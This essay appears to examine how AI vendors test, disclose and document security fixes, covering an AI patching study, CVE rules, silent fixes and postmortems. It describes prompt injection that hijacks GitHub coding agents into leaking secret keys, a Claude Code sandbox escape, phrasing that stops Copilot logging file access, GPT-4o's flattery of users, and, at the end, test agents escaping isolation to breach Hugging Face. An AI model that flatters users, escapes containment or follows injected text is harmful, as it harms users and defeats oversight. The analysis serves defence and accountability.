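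*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the official fixes in training. Each model worked in three ways: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking tool, and free exploration. The researchers combined each of these with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. Each model wrote 20 patches per combination, or 540 per vulnerability. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

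Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the software behaved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. According to Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, 49.3% of all patches left at least one exploit path open and 2.2% introduced a new one. The remaining 2.4% presumably did both.

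The models often blocked the route to the flaw that the report demonstrated but missed parallel routes. More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker's text could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the text, a point fix much like the email company's filter. The right repair was a class fix, replacing the component with a restricted one. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, a page about its research unit, counts only 17% of all the patches as robust repairs.

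According to Underhill, the models fixed the vulnerability in 65.0% of attempts with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. They often followed incorrect guidance even when the evidence contradicted it. A finder who isn't sure what caused a flaw should therefore say so in her report, in case the company passes her guess to a model as fact.

The study's exact percentages are uncertain because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, cites the paper's own finding that the automatic grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. It also describes how the Linux kernel's developers introduced a small bug in their first official fix for the Linux vulnerability and corrected it in the next change. Of 783 AI-written patches, 248 contained the same bug,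 and the graders caught it in 24 of them. This suggests that the 26.0% figure is, if anything, too high for clean fixes.

However, 1Password concedes that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. It also has no comparable figure for human programmers, and the Linux developers' first fix was defective too. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the study for ignoring earlier research and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits called it misleading. Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument because it is OpenAI's partner in a project whose patches the study criticised. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits.

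Still, the main lesson doesn't depend on the grades. Researchers found the 248 defective Linux patches by comparing code directly. 1Password published every patch, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Customers of a hosted AI system normally have no such data about its repairs.

### What a better test contains

A better test uses variants that the people making the repair haven't seen. Le and colleagues had one model fix 62 bugs in programs written in Go, with and without seeing the code that triggered each bug. Seeing that code raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%. But the share that passed the developers' own tests, which the model couldn't see, rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Engineers who know that the company will test their filter on one email may well build a filter that passes that test but fails on variants.

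Hidden tests can easily leak by accident. In an early version of Le and colleagues' set-up, an agent could read a folder containing the official fix, and it produced an identical patch. The team now keeps the agent's files separate from the evaluator's. An AI company could similarly have one group write the variants and another make the repair.

Testers should also try each variant on the old version of the system. If a variant never worked there, its failure on the new version doesn't show that the fix works. For a hosted system, normally only the vendor can run this test.

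Without ordinary tasks in the test, a company could get a perfect score by making the assistant refuse everything. The most useful ordinary tasks look a little like attacks, such as a genuine email from a colleague asking for a file. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, if the assistant handles 300 ordinary emails without a wrong refusal, its wrong-refusal rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 wrong refusals a day for a product that reads a million emails daily.

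The company then needs to repeat the whole test whenever it updates the model, to check that the update hasn't broken something that used to work. Programmers call this regression testing. A filter tuned to one model's behavior may work poorly on the next model, and retraining for an unrelated purpose can undo an earlier repair. Repeating the tests needn't cost much. If a company keeps tests for 200 past flaws and runs each 300 times, it needs 60,000 runs per update, which would cost $1,200 at an assumed two cents a run.

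The tests become less useful as they are reused, however. Once engineers have studied a variant that got through and changed the system to stop it, that variant can't show whether the fix works on variants they haven't seen, so someone has to write new ones. A company that keeps the same 60 variants for three years may report steadily better results without becoming any safer.

### Who should do the testing

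The vendor can run the most tests because it has the old version, the logs and no usage limits, but a bad result would also harm it the most. Its testers may miss the same problems as the engineers who made the fix, much as the models 1Password used as graders missed a bug that they kept writing themselves.

Cost also discourages vendors from testing thoroughly. In 1Password's study, each attempt to write and check a patch cost $2 to $3 on average, excluding the cost of confirming that the patch closed the vulnerability without changing anything else. Anthropic told 1Password that companies can now generate patches faster than they can verify them. It recommended running the patched software instead of only inspecting the code, with human experts as the final reviewers. This is good advice for Anthropic's own products too. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if some of those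 experts didn't work for the vendor.

The original finder can test a fix with little effort because one successful attack proves that it is incomplete. Suppose the email researcher writes 30 rewordings of her attack, tries each ten times and gets a file from two of them. She now knows that the company's filter doesn't cover the whole family of attacks, even though she has never seen the filter. If all 300 attempts fail, she has learned less, because she may have missed a rewording that works.

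The researcher who reported the flaw depends on the company to let her test the repair. She needs a working account, permission to continue after the company closes her report, and the date the repair went live. Otherwise she may test the old version by mistake, or lose her account for sending 300 suspicious emails. A company that wants her help could give her a test account with higher limits and pay her for her time, whether or not she breaks the repair. If it paid only for successes, she would have little reason to carefully record her failed attempts, which the company also needs.

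An independent evaluator, such as a university laboratory or a government institute, can keep one set of variants secret from all vendors and test several companies' products with it. That would show whether a repair is good by industry standards, which neither the vendor nor the finder can easily tell. But the evaluator needs the vendor's permission for large-scale testing, and if the vendor also pays for the work and decides whether to publish it, customers have little reason to treat the result as independent. Evaluators also make mistakes, so they should publish their methods and let people challenge them.

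For most flaws, a test by the vendor and a retest by the person who found the flaw are probably enough. Outside evaluators are scarce and would do better to focus on flaws that could hurt many people and on a random sample of the rest, so that vendors can't predict which repairs the evaluators will examine.

### What a company can publish

A company can publish most of this evidence without printing the attack. The email company might announce that it added an input filter on 20 March and then tested it with 60 rewordings of the attack that its engineers hadn't seen, running each ten times. Before the filter, 84 of the 600 runs (14%) leaked a file, and afterwards 9 (1.5%) did. The filter also wrongly stopped 4 of 1,000 ordinary emails. Customers can see from this that the filter prevents most of the leaks and that the company still needs to build the approval step, while attackers learn nothing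 about how to word a message.

The company should also state in the notice how many of the 60 rewordings caused the 9 leaks. If one rewording caused them all, it worked in nine of its ten runs, a serious weakness that the 1.5% average hides. Repeated runs of the same rewording are not independent samples of what an attacker might write, so the company shouldn't apply the 3 ÷ n rule with n = 600.

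Attackers who read that 9 runs still leaked will learn that the filter can be beaten. That is a fair reason to withhold the number until the approval step is ready, but not to withhold the date or the kind of repair.

Customers also need to know what the company counted. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) suggests asking sellers of AI patching tools whether they tested more than the original crash, and how they counted timeouts and errors. The last question also applies to the email assistant. If it crashed in 100 of the 600 runs before it could send anything, the company learned nothing from those 100, and counting them as clean would make the filter look more effective than the test showed.

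A company can also commit itself to a test in advance without revealing it. Before testing, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the file of attack variants, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string if the file includes enough random text. Later the company gives the file to an evaluator, or publishes it once the attack is harmless. Anyone with the file can then recompute the string and confirm that the company didn't drop the variants its fix failed to stop. The hash doesn't prove that the variants were any good or that the company reported the results honestly, so someone outside the company still has to run the test.

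## Public records of fixes, and fixes made without notice

The email company can publish its test results only if it is willing to tell customers about the flaw. Some companies instead choose a silent fix, repairing a vulnerability without telling the public or the affected users. Even if the repair is excellent, outsiders can't tell when it happened or what it changed, and if the flaw comes back they will probably take it for a new one.

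### Who can assign a CVE identifier

A vulnerability usually enters the public record through a CVE identifier. The bodies that may assign one include software vendors, open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and bounty platforms. Under the CVE Program's rules, the assigner whose scope best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign an identifier. This is often the vendor, which then decides first whether to create a public record even though it has the most to lose from one.

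If a vendor refuses to assign an identifier or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists, at least when the flaw is already public. If one does, the Root must get another assigner to issue the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

A finder has a harder time getting a CVE identifier while the flaw is still private. If the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, she has to go through a dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts that it is one but won't assign an identifier, the rules seem to let her ask an assigner of last resort. A CVE record also has to refer to another public page about the flaw, so somebody must be willing to publish one.

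A rule that took effect on 25 August 2026 may help finders whose bounty terms require silence. Assigners must now offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would hinder publishing a record. An assigner that does not do so loses its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier.

The rules treat hosted systems much like other software. Assigners should publish a vulnerability and give it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their own risk. When every affected product is hosted, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", so customers looking only for fixes to install can filter out the record.

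However, "should" in these rules means "recommended", and only "must" is binding. The programme has to review serious or repeated breaches and can remove an assigner's status, but a company can ignore a recommendation for years without breaching the rules.

One recommendation is that assigners should not normally count getting past an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability, which could cause problems for prompt injection. The email company's filter is such a detector, so a reworded message that gets past it might not qualify. The file leak still should, because the assistant gave private data to an outsider, whatever the filter did.

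### What the companies promise to publish

OpenAI's policy of November 2025 describes when it assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products. It generally assigns them to exploitable, important flaws in software it distributes, but not to "server-side issues", meaning flaws in the part that runs on its own machines. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model safety flaws. It also covers only flaws that come to light outside OpenAI's standard internal security work, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to recording those its own staff find.

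It is doubtful whether this complies with the CVE Program's rules, which forbid assigners to refuse an identifier solely because a product is a cloud service. OpenAI could answer that its reason is that users have nothing to install, not that the product is a cloud service. That would address only part of the recommendation, since a server-side flaw can do significant harm even when users have nothing to install. However, the word "generally" leaves OpenAI free to make exceptions.

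The policy may also weaken OpenAI's own position. Under the programme's rules, a company that documents in advance that it won't assign has already refused. If a server-side flaw in ChatGPT became public, a finder could therefore argue that a Root should take up the question without waiting 72 hours for OpenAI's reply.

Excluding jailbreaks is easier to defend, since a jailbreak may not meet the definition of a vulnerability. But OpenAI sends jailbreak reports to other channels, and its policy does not commit it to keeping a public record of what happens to them there.

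In June 2024, Microsoft (2024) pointed out that the word "or" in the CVE Program's recommendation makes significant harm a sufficient reason to issue an identifier, even if customers have nothing to do. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes Microsoft's resulting pledge to issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers need to act. Microsoft admitted that cloud providers had until then not disclosed flaws they had repaired unless customers needed to act.

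It has kept issuing such records. In May 2026 it published eight for critical flaws in services it runs itself, all already repaired and with no known attacks (Security Point Break, 2026). A record like this establishes that the flaw existed and which service it affected, though it doesn't let a customer test the repair.

Anthropic's practice is mixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) is an example of proper disclosure. The entry describes a flaw in Claude Code that could have let malicious code run outside its restricted environment, names the version that fixed it and links to an advisory. The code-hosting site GitHub assigned the identifier. For the hosted chatbot Claude.ai, people who found flaws have had to supply some of the public record themselves. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes three flaws that together could have exposed a user's past conversations. Anthropic had fixed one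 of them when the post appeared and was still working on the others.

Google plans to publish bounty reports that earn at least $10,000, which would create a record even for flaws without a CVE identifier. How many flaws this covers would depend on how much Google pays for each report. A report about its Gemini coding agent earned about an eighth of the required amount.

### The gap in Copilot's audit logs

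Organisations keep audit logs to see who opened which file. If an employee copies confidential documents before leaving for a competitor, the log may be the only evidence. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, was trying to generate log entries for a product he was developing when he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the customer's log. He then found that a user could deliberately prevent the entry from being logged by phrasing a request in a certain way.

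Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives his account of what followed:

- 4 July 2025: Korman finds the fault and reports it to Microsoft.
- 7 July: Microsoft marks his report as "reproducing".
- 10 July: Copilot's behaviour changes, but the status of the report doesn't. Korman asks what is going on, and Microsoft changes the status to "develop" without an explanation.
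- 2 August: Microsoft tells him that the full fix will arrive on 17 August and that he may publish from the 18th. He asks about a CVE identifier. Microsoft answers that it assigns them "when customers need to take action to stay protected".
- Between 2 and 14 August: Korman points to Microsoft's own published policy. Microsoft replies that it has rated the flaw "important" and not "critical", a rating that it hadn't mentioned before.
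- 14 August: Microsoft says on a call that it has no plans to tell customers.

Microsoft's first answer contradicted its 2024 pledge, but Korman concedes that the second did not, because the pledge covered only critical flaws. He objects to that threshold because the CVE Program also recommends an identifier whenever people outside the company need to assess their own risk.

Korman's argument is stronger. A severity rating describes how much damage an attack could do, but these customers needed to know that their records might be incomplete. A hospital that must be able to show who opened a patient's file can't do that from a log with gaps, and nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft filled them. A customer who knew about the fault could at least look for other evidence before telling a court or a regulator that nobody had opened a file.

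The fault was also older than Korman knew. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Customers' logs may therefore have been unreliable for at least a year. If Microsoft had published a record after the first report, Korman could have looked it up and asked why the fault was still there.

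Microsoft's position comes only from the replies that Korman quotes, and nobody outside the company knows how many accesses went unrecorded. Korman thinks that any organisation using Copilot probably has an incomplete log. He infers this from having found the fault by accident, in a chat he could no longer retrieve. Microsoft could have settled the question by disclosing how many accesses were missing. When heise online reported on the case, the company had informed neither its customers nor the public, and neither account mentions any later notice.

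### Three coding agents, three payments and no advisories

A coding agent is an AI system that works on source code for a developer. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found that three such agents on GitHub could be hijacked by prompt injection in text that outsiders can post there. A hijacked agent could reveal the secret keys that a project uses to access other services. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him confirm that the same approach worked on more than one company's agent.

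ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's own account, and BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* sets out his dates.

| Agent | Guan reports it | Company pays | Amount | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
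| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | $500 | Unclear |

Google paid $1,337, according to both Guan's account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls the amount undisclosed, but since the other two reports agree, there is little reason to doubt the figure. Google also credited five researchers by name, according to ThreatCluster's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

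The Next Web found that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, 141 days after Anthropic's fix. SecurityWeek later added a description of what Google had changed, but that information came from Guan, not Google.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100, the same as its current reward for a documentation change. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Users should be told this before they install the tool. People who had already installed it also needed to know, but they had little reason to reread the documentation.

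GitHub at first closed the report, saying both that the issue was known and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan then used GitHub's code to show that the company had tried to prevent this kind of leak, and GitHub reopened the report. It eventually called the problem an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. BestHub lists a fix on 4 March, but GitHub's reply, as Guan quotes it, doesn't mention one. With an advisory, users would have known whether GitHub had fixed the problem.

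The two known changes look like point fixes. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had disallowed one tool rather than limiting the agent to the tools it needs, and that Google's agent kept the same tools. He thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass.

In this case, fixing the vulnerability without notice does the most harm to people on old versions. Developers often "pin" a tool, meaning they stay on one version so that it doesn't change unexpectedly. Someone who pinned Anthropic's agent before the fix would still have the vulnerable version, and a security scanner that checks for CVE identifiers would not flag it. GitHub's Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's servers, so its users don't have this problem.

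### A silent fix in installed software

Guan later reported a flaw in Claude Code itself. That case is harder to excuse because programmers install the tool on their own machines. Claude Code has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which internet addresses it can reach, and the flaw allowed connections to addresses the user had meant to block.

A null-byte flaw that allowed escape from Claude Code's sandbox was present from 20 October 2025, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*. The fix appeared in Anthropic's public code on 27 March 2026 and in a release on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before hearing from him, and the date of the public code supports this. But ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*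 notes that the company assigned no CVE identifier and left the fix out of its release notes.

Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports Guan's complaint that Anthropic had, for the second time in five months, fixed a hole in the sandbox without an advisory for Claude Code. The earlier hole did get an identifier, but Penligent explains that the identifier refers to a component called sandbox-runtime. A user searching for problems in Claude Code could easily have missed it.

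Guan and Anthropic also disagree about which version first contained the fix. In *Anthropic Claude Code sandbox bypass allows second data exfiltration exploit*, Guan says it was 2.1.90, released on 1 April, while Anthropic says it was 2.1.88. Guan counts about 130 published versions with at least one of the two holes. Without an advisory listing the affected versions, a programmer still running 2.1.89 can't tell whether she has the fix.

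### Whether silence protects users

Companies that run hosted systems can argue that there's no point in telling users about a repair that requires no action from them. An email customer can't install the company's filter, and most customers would ignore a notice about it. Microsoft acknowledged in its 2024 announcement that not all customers want to spend time on such notices. The tag for hosted services mostly solves this problem, since uninterested customers can filter out the records while a bank's security team can still read them.

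The argument also covers only future harm. A repair stops the next leak, but without notice a customer may never learn that a file may have leaked last month. Only the customer knows whether that file held anything sensitive, such as a list of patients. Likewise, in the Copilot case, only the customers knew which investigations and legal cases depended on the logs.

A better argument for silence is that details help attackers. If a company has blocked only the original attack, an exact description of it helps others look for variants. This justifies withholding the method, perhaps for a long time, but not the product, the dates or the kind of data at risk. An attacker learns very little from a statement such as "between May and August the assistant could send attachments to outsiders".

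When a vendor fixes a flaw in installed software without notice, attackers may learn about it while users don't. Anthropic's sandbox repair was visible in its public code on 27 March, four days before it shipped. With an AI model's help, attackers could work out the flaw from the patch alone, so they may not need an advisory. Users need one because few of them read code changes, and they may put off updating if the release notes don't mention security.

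The Next Web suggests that companies hesitate because prompt injection is hard to classify, since the flaw comes from how a model behaves rather than from a faulty line of code. This explanation has some merit, because fixes are often partial and a company may not know when to call a flaw "fixed". But EchoLeak and SearchLeak, two other flaws in AI products, received CVE identifiers. The CVE Program recommends an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a company can disclose in a public record that its repair is incomplete.

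When companies fix flaws without notice, outsiders also cannot count how often a flaw comes back. Suppose a company quietly repairs the same leak in March, July and November, each time after a report from a different person. All three people may believe they found something new, and only the company can see that its first two repairs failed. If the leak had a public identifier, outsiders could compare each new report with the earlier record, whether the assigner kept that identifier after an incomplete fix or issued a new one.

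However, a company that publishes eight critical flaws looks less secure than one that publishes none, though the second may have had twenty. As long as customers compare companies by counting records, each company has a reason to publish fewer than its rivals. A publication threshold that every company had to follow would remove some of this disadvantage.

Not every fix needs a public notice. An AI company might adjust its filters several times a week, and if it announced every change, the important ones would be easy to miss. Beyond any notice the law requires, a reasonable rule would be to publish when a flaw could have exposed or altered a customer's data, when it made the customer's own records unreliable, or when people may still be running a vulnerable version. The Copilot fault, the leaking coding agents and the sandbox flaw would all have qualified.

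### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Anthropic has built a tool that addresses part of this problem, but it uses the tool for flaws in other people's software. Its models search open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and a public ledger lists what they find. The ledger relies on cryptographic hashes, which commit Anthropic to a finding in the same way that they can commit a company to a test. An entry goes through three stages:

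1. Anthropic writes the finding into a file that includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings so far. It publishes only the hash of this file and a date.
2. Once it has reported the flaw to the project's maintainers, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure deadline has passed, it names the project and the type of flaw and normally publishes the file, so that anyone can check it against the hash.

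If the file matches the hash, it existed when the hash was first published and hasn't been altered since. Anthropic can't quietly soften the description or lower its original severity rating. If an outside firm later changes its own rating, the page shows both ratings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

The ledger's dates are less certain than its contents. Anthropic takes each entry's "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider therefore needs an independent copy of the ledger from a given day to prove that a finding existed on that day.

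Anthropic had 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November 2026. It gives the following totals for the programme on that date.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

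The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers and says they may include false positives, so some entries in the ledger may not be real vulnerabilities.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when a patch has landed after the report, which doesn't prove that the repair works. The patch might stop only the reported example, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed it. This weakness is tolerable for open-source software because anyone can read the patch and test it.

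The findings had 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories in total, and some had both. Anthropic leaves the decision to publish an advisory to the maintainers, and some of them have shipped a fix without one. Silent fixes also appear to be fairly common outside AI companies.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the ledger is complete, because Anthropic decides what goes in. If it withdraws an entry before revealing it, only the hash and the date remain, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries but can't read them. To its credit, Anthropic doesn't delete hashes. In November it reported lower totals than in October because many of its findings turned out to be duplicates of one another, and it marked those entries in the ledger and explained the change.

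### What a ledger would show about a company's own products

Suppose the email company kept a ledger of this kind for reports about its assistant. When the researcher's report arrived on 3 March, the company would publish a hash of it and give her the file, so she could check that the company had recorded what she sent. Everyone else would see an entry with a date, a severity rating and the status "open". In August, with the approval step still missing, customers would see that a serious flaw had been open for five months, but not what it was.

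A ledger could also settle disputes about who found a flaw first. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the hosted version of Claude that let a malicious website extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed it but paid no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the problem. That may well be true, but the finder had to take Anthropic's word for it. A hash of its internal record, published before the report arrived, would have proved the claim. In the sandbox case, the public code served the same purpose.

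For a hosted assistant, the status "patched" would be weaker evidence of a repair than it is in the present ledger, because outsiders would have only the company's statement. When a maintainer repairs an open-source program, outsiders can see the new code. The company could partly make up for this by attaching its test results to the entry, or by letting the finder check the repair and recording her answer.

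The ledger would also need a date for publishing the contents of its entries, and Anthropic's inbound policy doesn't set one. Without that date, a company could publish hundreds of hashes and never reveal what any of them stood for. It could also withdraw embarrassing entries before their contents were published, unless an outside reviewer had the right to read them.

An outside researcher could complain if a flaw she reported never appeared in the public record of fixes, but nobody outside the company would notice a missing entry for a flaw its own staff had found.

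## What a public postmortem must show

A postmortem should explain how a flaw got into the product and why nobody caught it. An entry in a public ledger can show when the company fixed the flaw, but not how or why it was missed. Companies usually write a postmortem after an incident, but many don't publish it. When a company does, outsiders can compare its explanation with what they saw, and check a few months later whether it kept the promises it listed.

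### The parts of a useful postmortem

Suppose the email company learns in August that its assistant has sent a customer's payroll file to a stranger. A useful postmortem would have five parts:

1. A dated timeline. It should run from the day the flaw entered the product to the day the company told customers, and it should include the researcher's report of 3 March.
2. The people affected. The company should give the number of customers whose files leaked, the kind of data in the files, and the number of other customers it can't rule out.
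3. The causes. The root cause is the condition that made the failure possible, here an assistant that could attach any file without asking. Contributing causes made the failure likelier or worse, such as a filter that engineers had built around one message.
4. The reason existing checks missed the problem. The company had tested its filter only on the researcher's original wording.
5. Corrective actions, each with an owner, a date and a test.

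Companies tend to be vaguest about corrective actions. A promise to "strengthen our testing" sets no deadline and no standard for judging whether the company kept it. The email company could instead promise that its head of engineering will release the approval step by 30 September, and that it will then publish the results of trying 60 new rewordings ten times each. If the approval step were late, anyone would know whom to ask about it.

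The root cause a company names largely determines the remedy. If the email company blames the stranger's message, it will build a better filter, and if it blames the missing approval step, it will add one. Most failures have several causes, so a company has some freedom to pick the one cheapest to fix. A reader can ask whether the remedy is a class fix or only a point fix.

### Blameless reviews and management's choices

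Engineers who run large online services often write "blameless" postmortems. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for the method in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google's engineers recommended it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, then ask why the wrong action seemed right. People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, which keeps the company from learning from them.

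For example, an engineer at the email company might release a new filter without running the old tests. A reviewer looking for someone to blame would stop there, and the company might fire her. In a blameless postmortem, the reviewer would ask how she was able to skip the tests, and might find that they took six hours and that the release software let anyone skip them. Fixing both problems would also protect customers if another engineer made the same mistake.

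Critics of the method worry that it can hide management's choices. The tests may have taken six hours because an executive refused to pay for more machines. The engineer may have skipped them because the same executive had promised to deliver the new filter to a customer that afternoon. If the company attributes the leak to "a gap in our release process", it protects the engineer, who needed protection, but also the executive, who had far more power to prevent it.

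The method doesn't require this omission. A company can describe a decision by the role of the person who made it, what that person knew and why they chose as they did, without naming or punishing anyone. It can also make someone responsible for the repair, as the sample postmortem in Google's book does by listing an owner for every action. But managers usually approve a public postmortem, and they have an obvious reason to cut their own decisions from it.

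### OpenAI's two posts on sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved, so this was a flaw rather than a vulnerability.

OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), appeared on 29 April. In it, the company apologised, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to refine its training, add guardrails and let more users test models before release. The programmer Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good postmortem of a service outage.

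The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a clear timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

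OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. A comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs ratings would have let outsiders judge how much the ratings mattered.

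OpenAI's account of why its checks failed is better. Its automated tests and a small user trial gave good results, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Few companies disclose that they overruled their own testers. But OpenAI didn't identify who made the decision, even by role, or explain why the launch couldn't wait for a closer look.

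OpenAI also gave no figure for how many people had received the update or been harmed. Its first post mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which gives only a rough sense of scale. After a newspaper article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling", Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare companies' public statements with what they did next. Such harms are hard to count, and many may have been unrelated to this update, but OpenAI could still have reported how many conversations took place on the faulty version.

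OpenAI listed six improvements, none with an owner or a completion date. Outsiders can check its promise to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, but they can't easily check its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch, because a blocked launch normally leaves no public trace.

OpenAI had said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and there is some evidence that it did. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, gave sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. The scores don't show how bad a result would have to be for OpenAI to postpone a launch.

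### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse answers. Some suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening the model to save computing power. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality output too often.

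Before its full postmortem, Anthropic posted short notices on its status page. Willison (2025) reproduces one that described a bug affecting "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* later explained that a routine change on 29 August had sent more requests to the wrong servers, and that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Both can be accurate, since the average over a month may be far below the worst hour. But a customer who read only the notice would probably have guessed a figure much lower than 16%.

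The share of requests affected can also understate the share of users affected. If 1% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one bad answer. Anthropic reported that around 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. It also gave separate figures for customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds. The routing bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud, so customers there could mostly rule it out.

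Anthropic conceded that its tests hadn't detected the drop in quality users described. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss a fault. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations, so they had trouble finding examples to study. These explanations are specific enough for an outsider to see how each would lead to a remedy.

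One claim in the postmortem is much harder to check. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The claim may well be true, but a company that did reduce quality would have reason to say the same. Outsiders could run a fixed set of questions every day and publish the scores, which would reveal another drop in quality but not whether Anthropic had caused it deliberately.

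Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tests that run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) described these as changes to internal processes. The changes had no owners or deadlines. Anthropic could show whether the new tests work by recreating the August bugs, running the tests on them, and publishing the results. This would take little effort and reveal nothing about its customers.

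On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) promised users a technical postmortem the following week, and Anthropic published it on 17 September. Because the promise had a date, anyone could have noticed if Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic also said that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, so customers can't assume that they will get an equally detailed postmortem of the next long fault.

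### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data.

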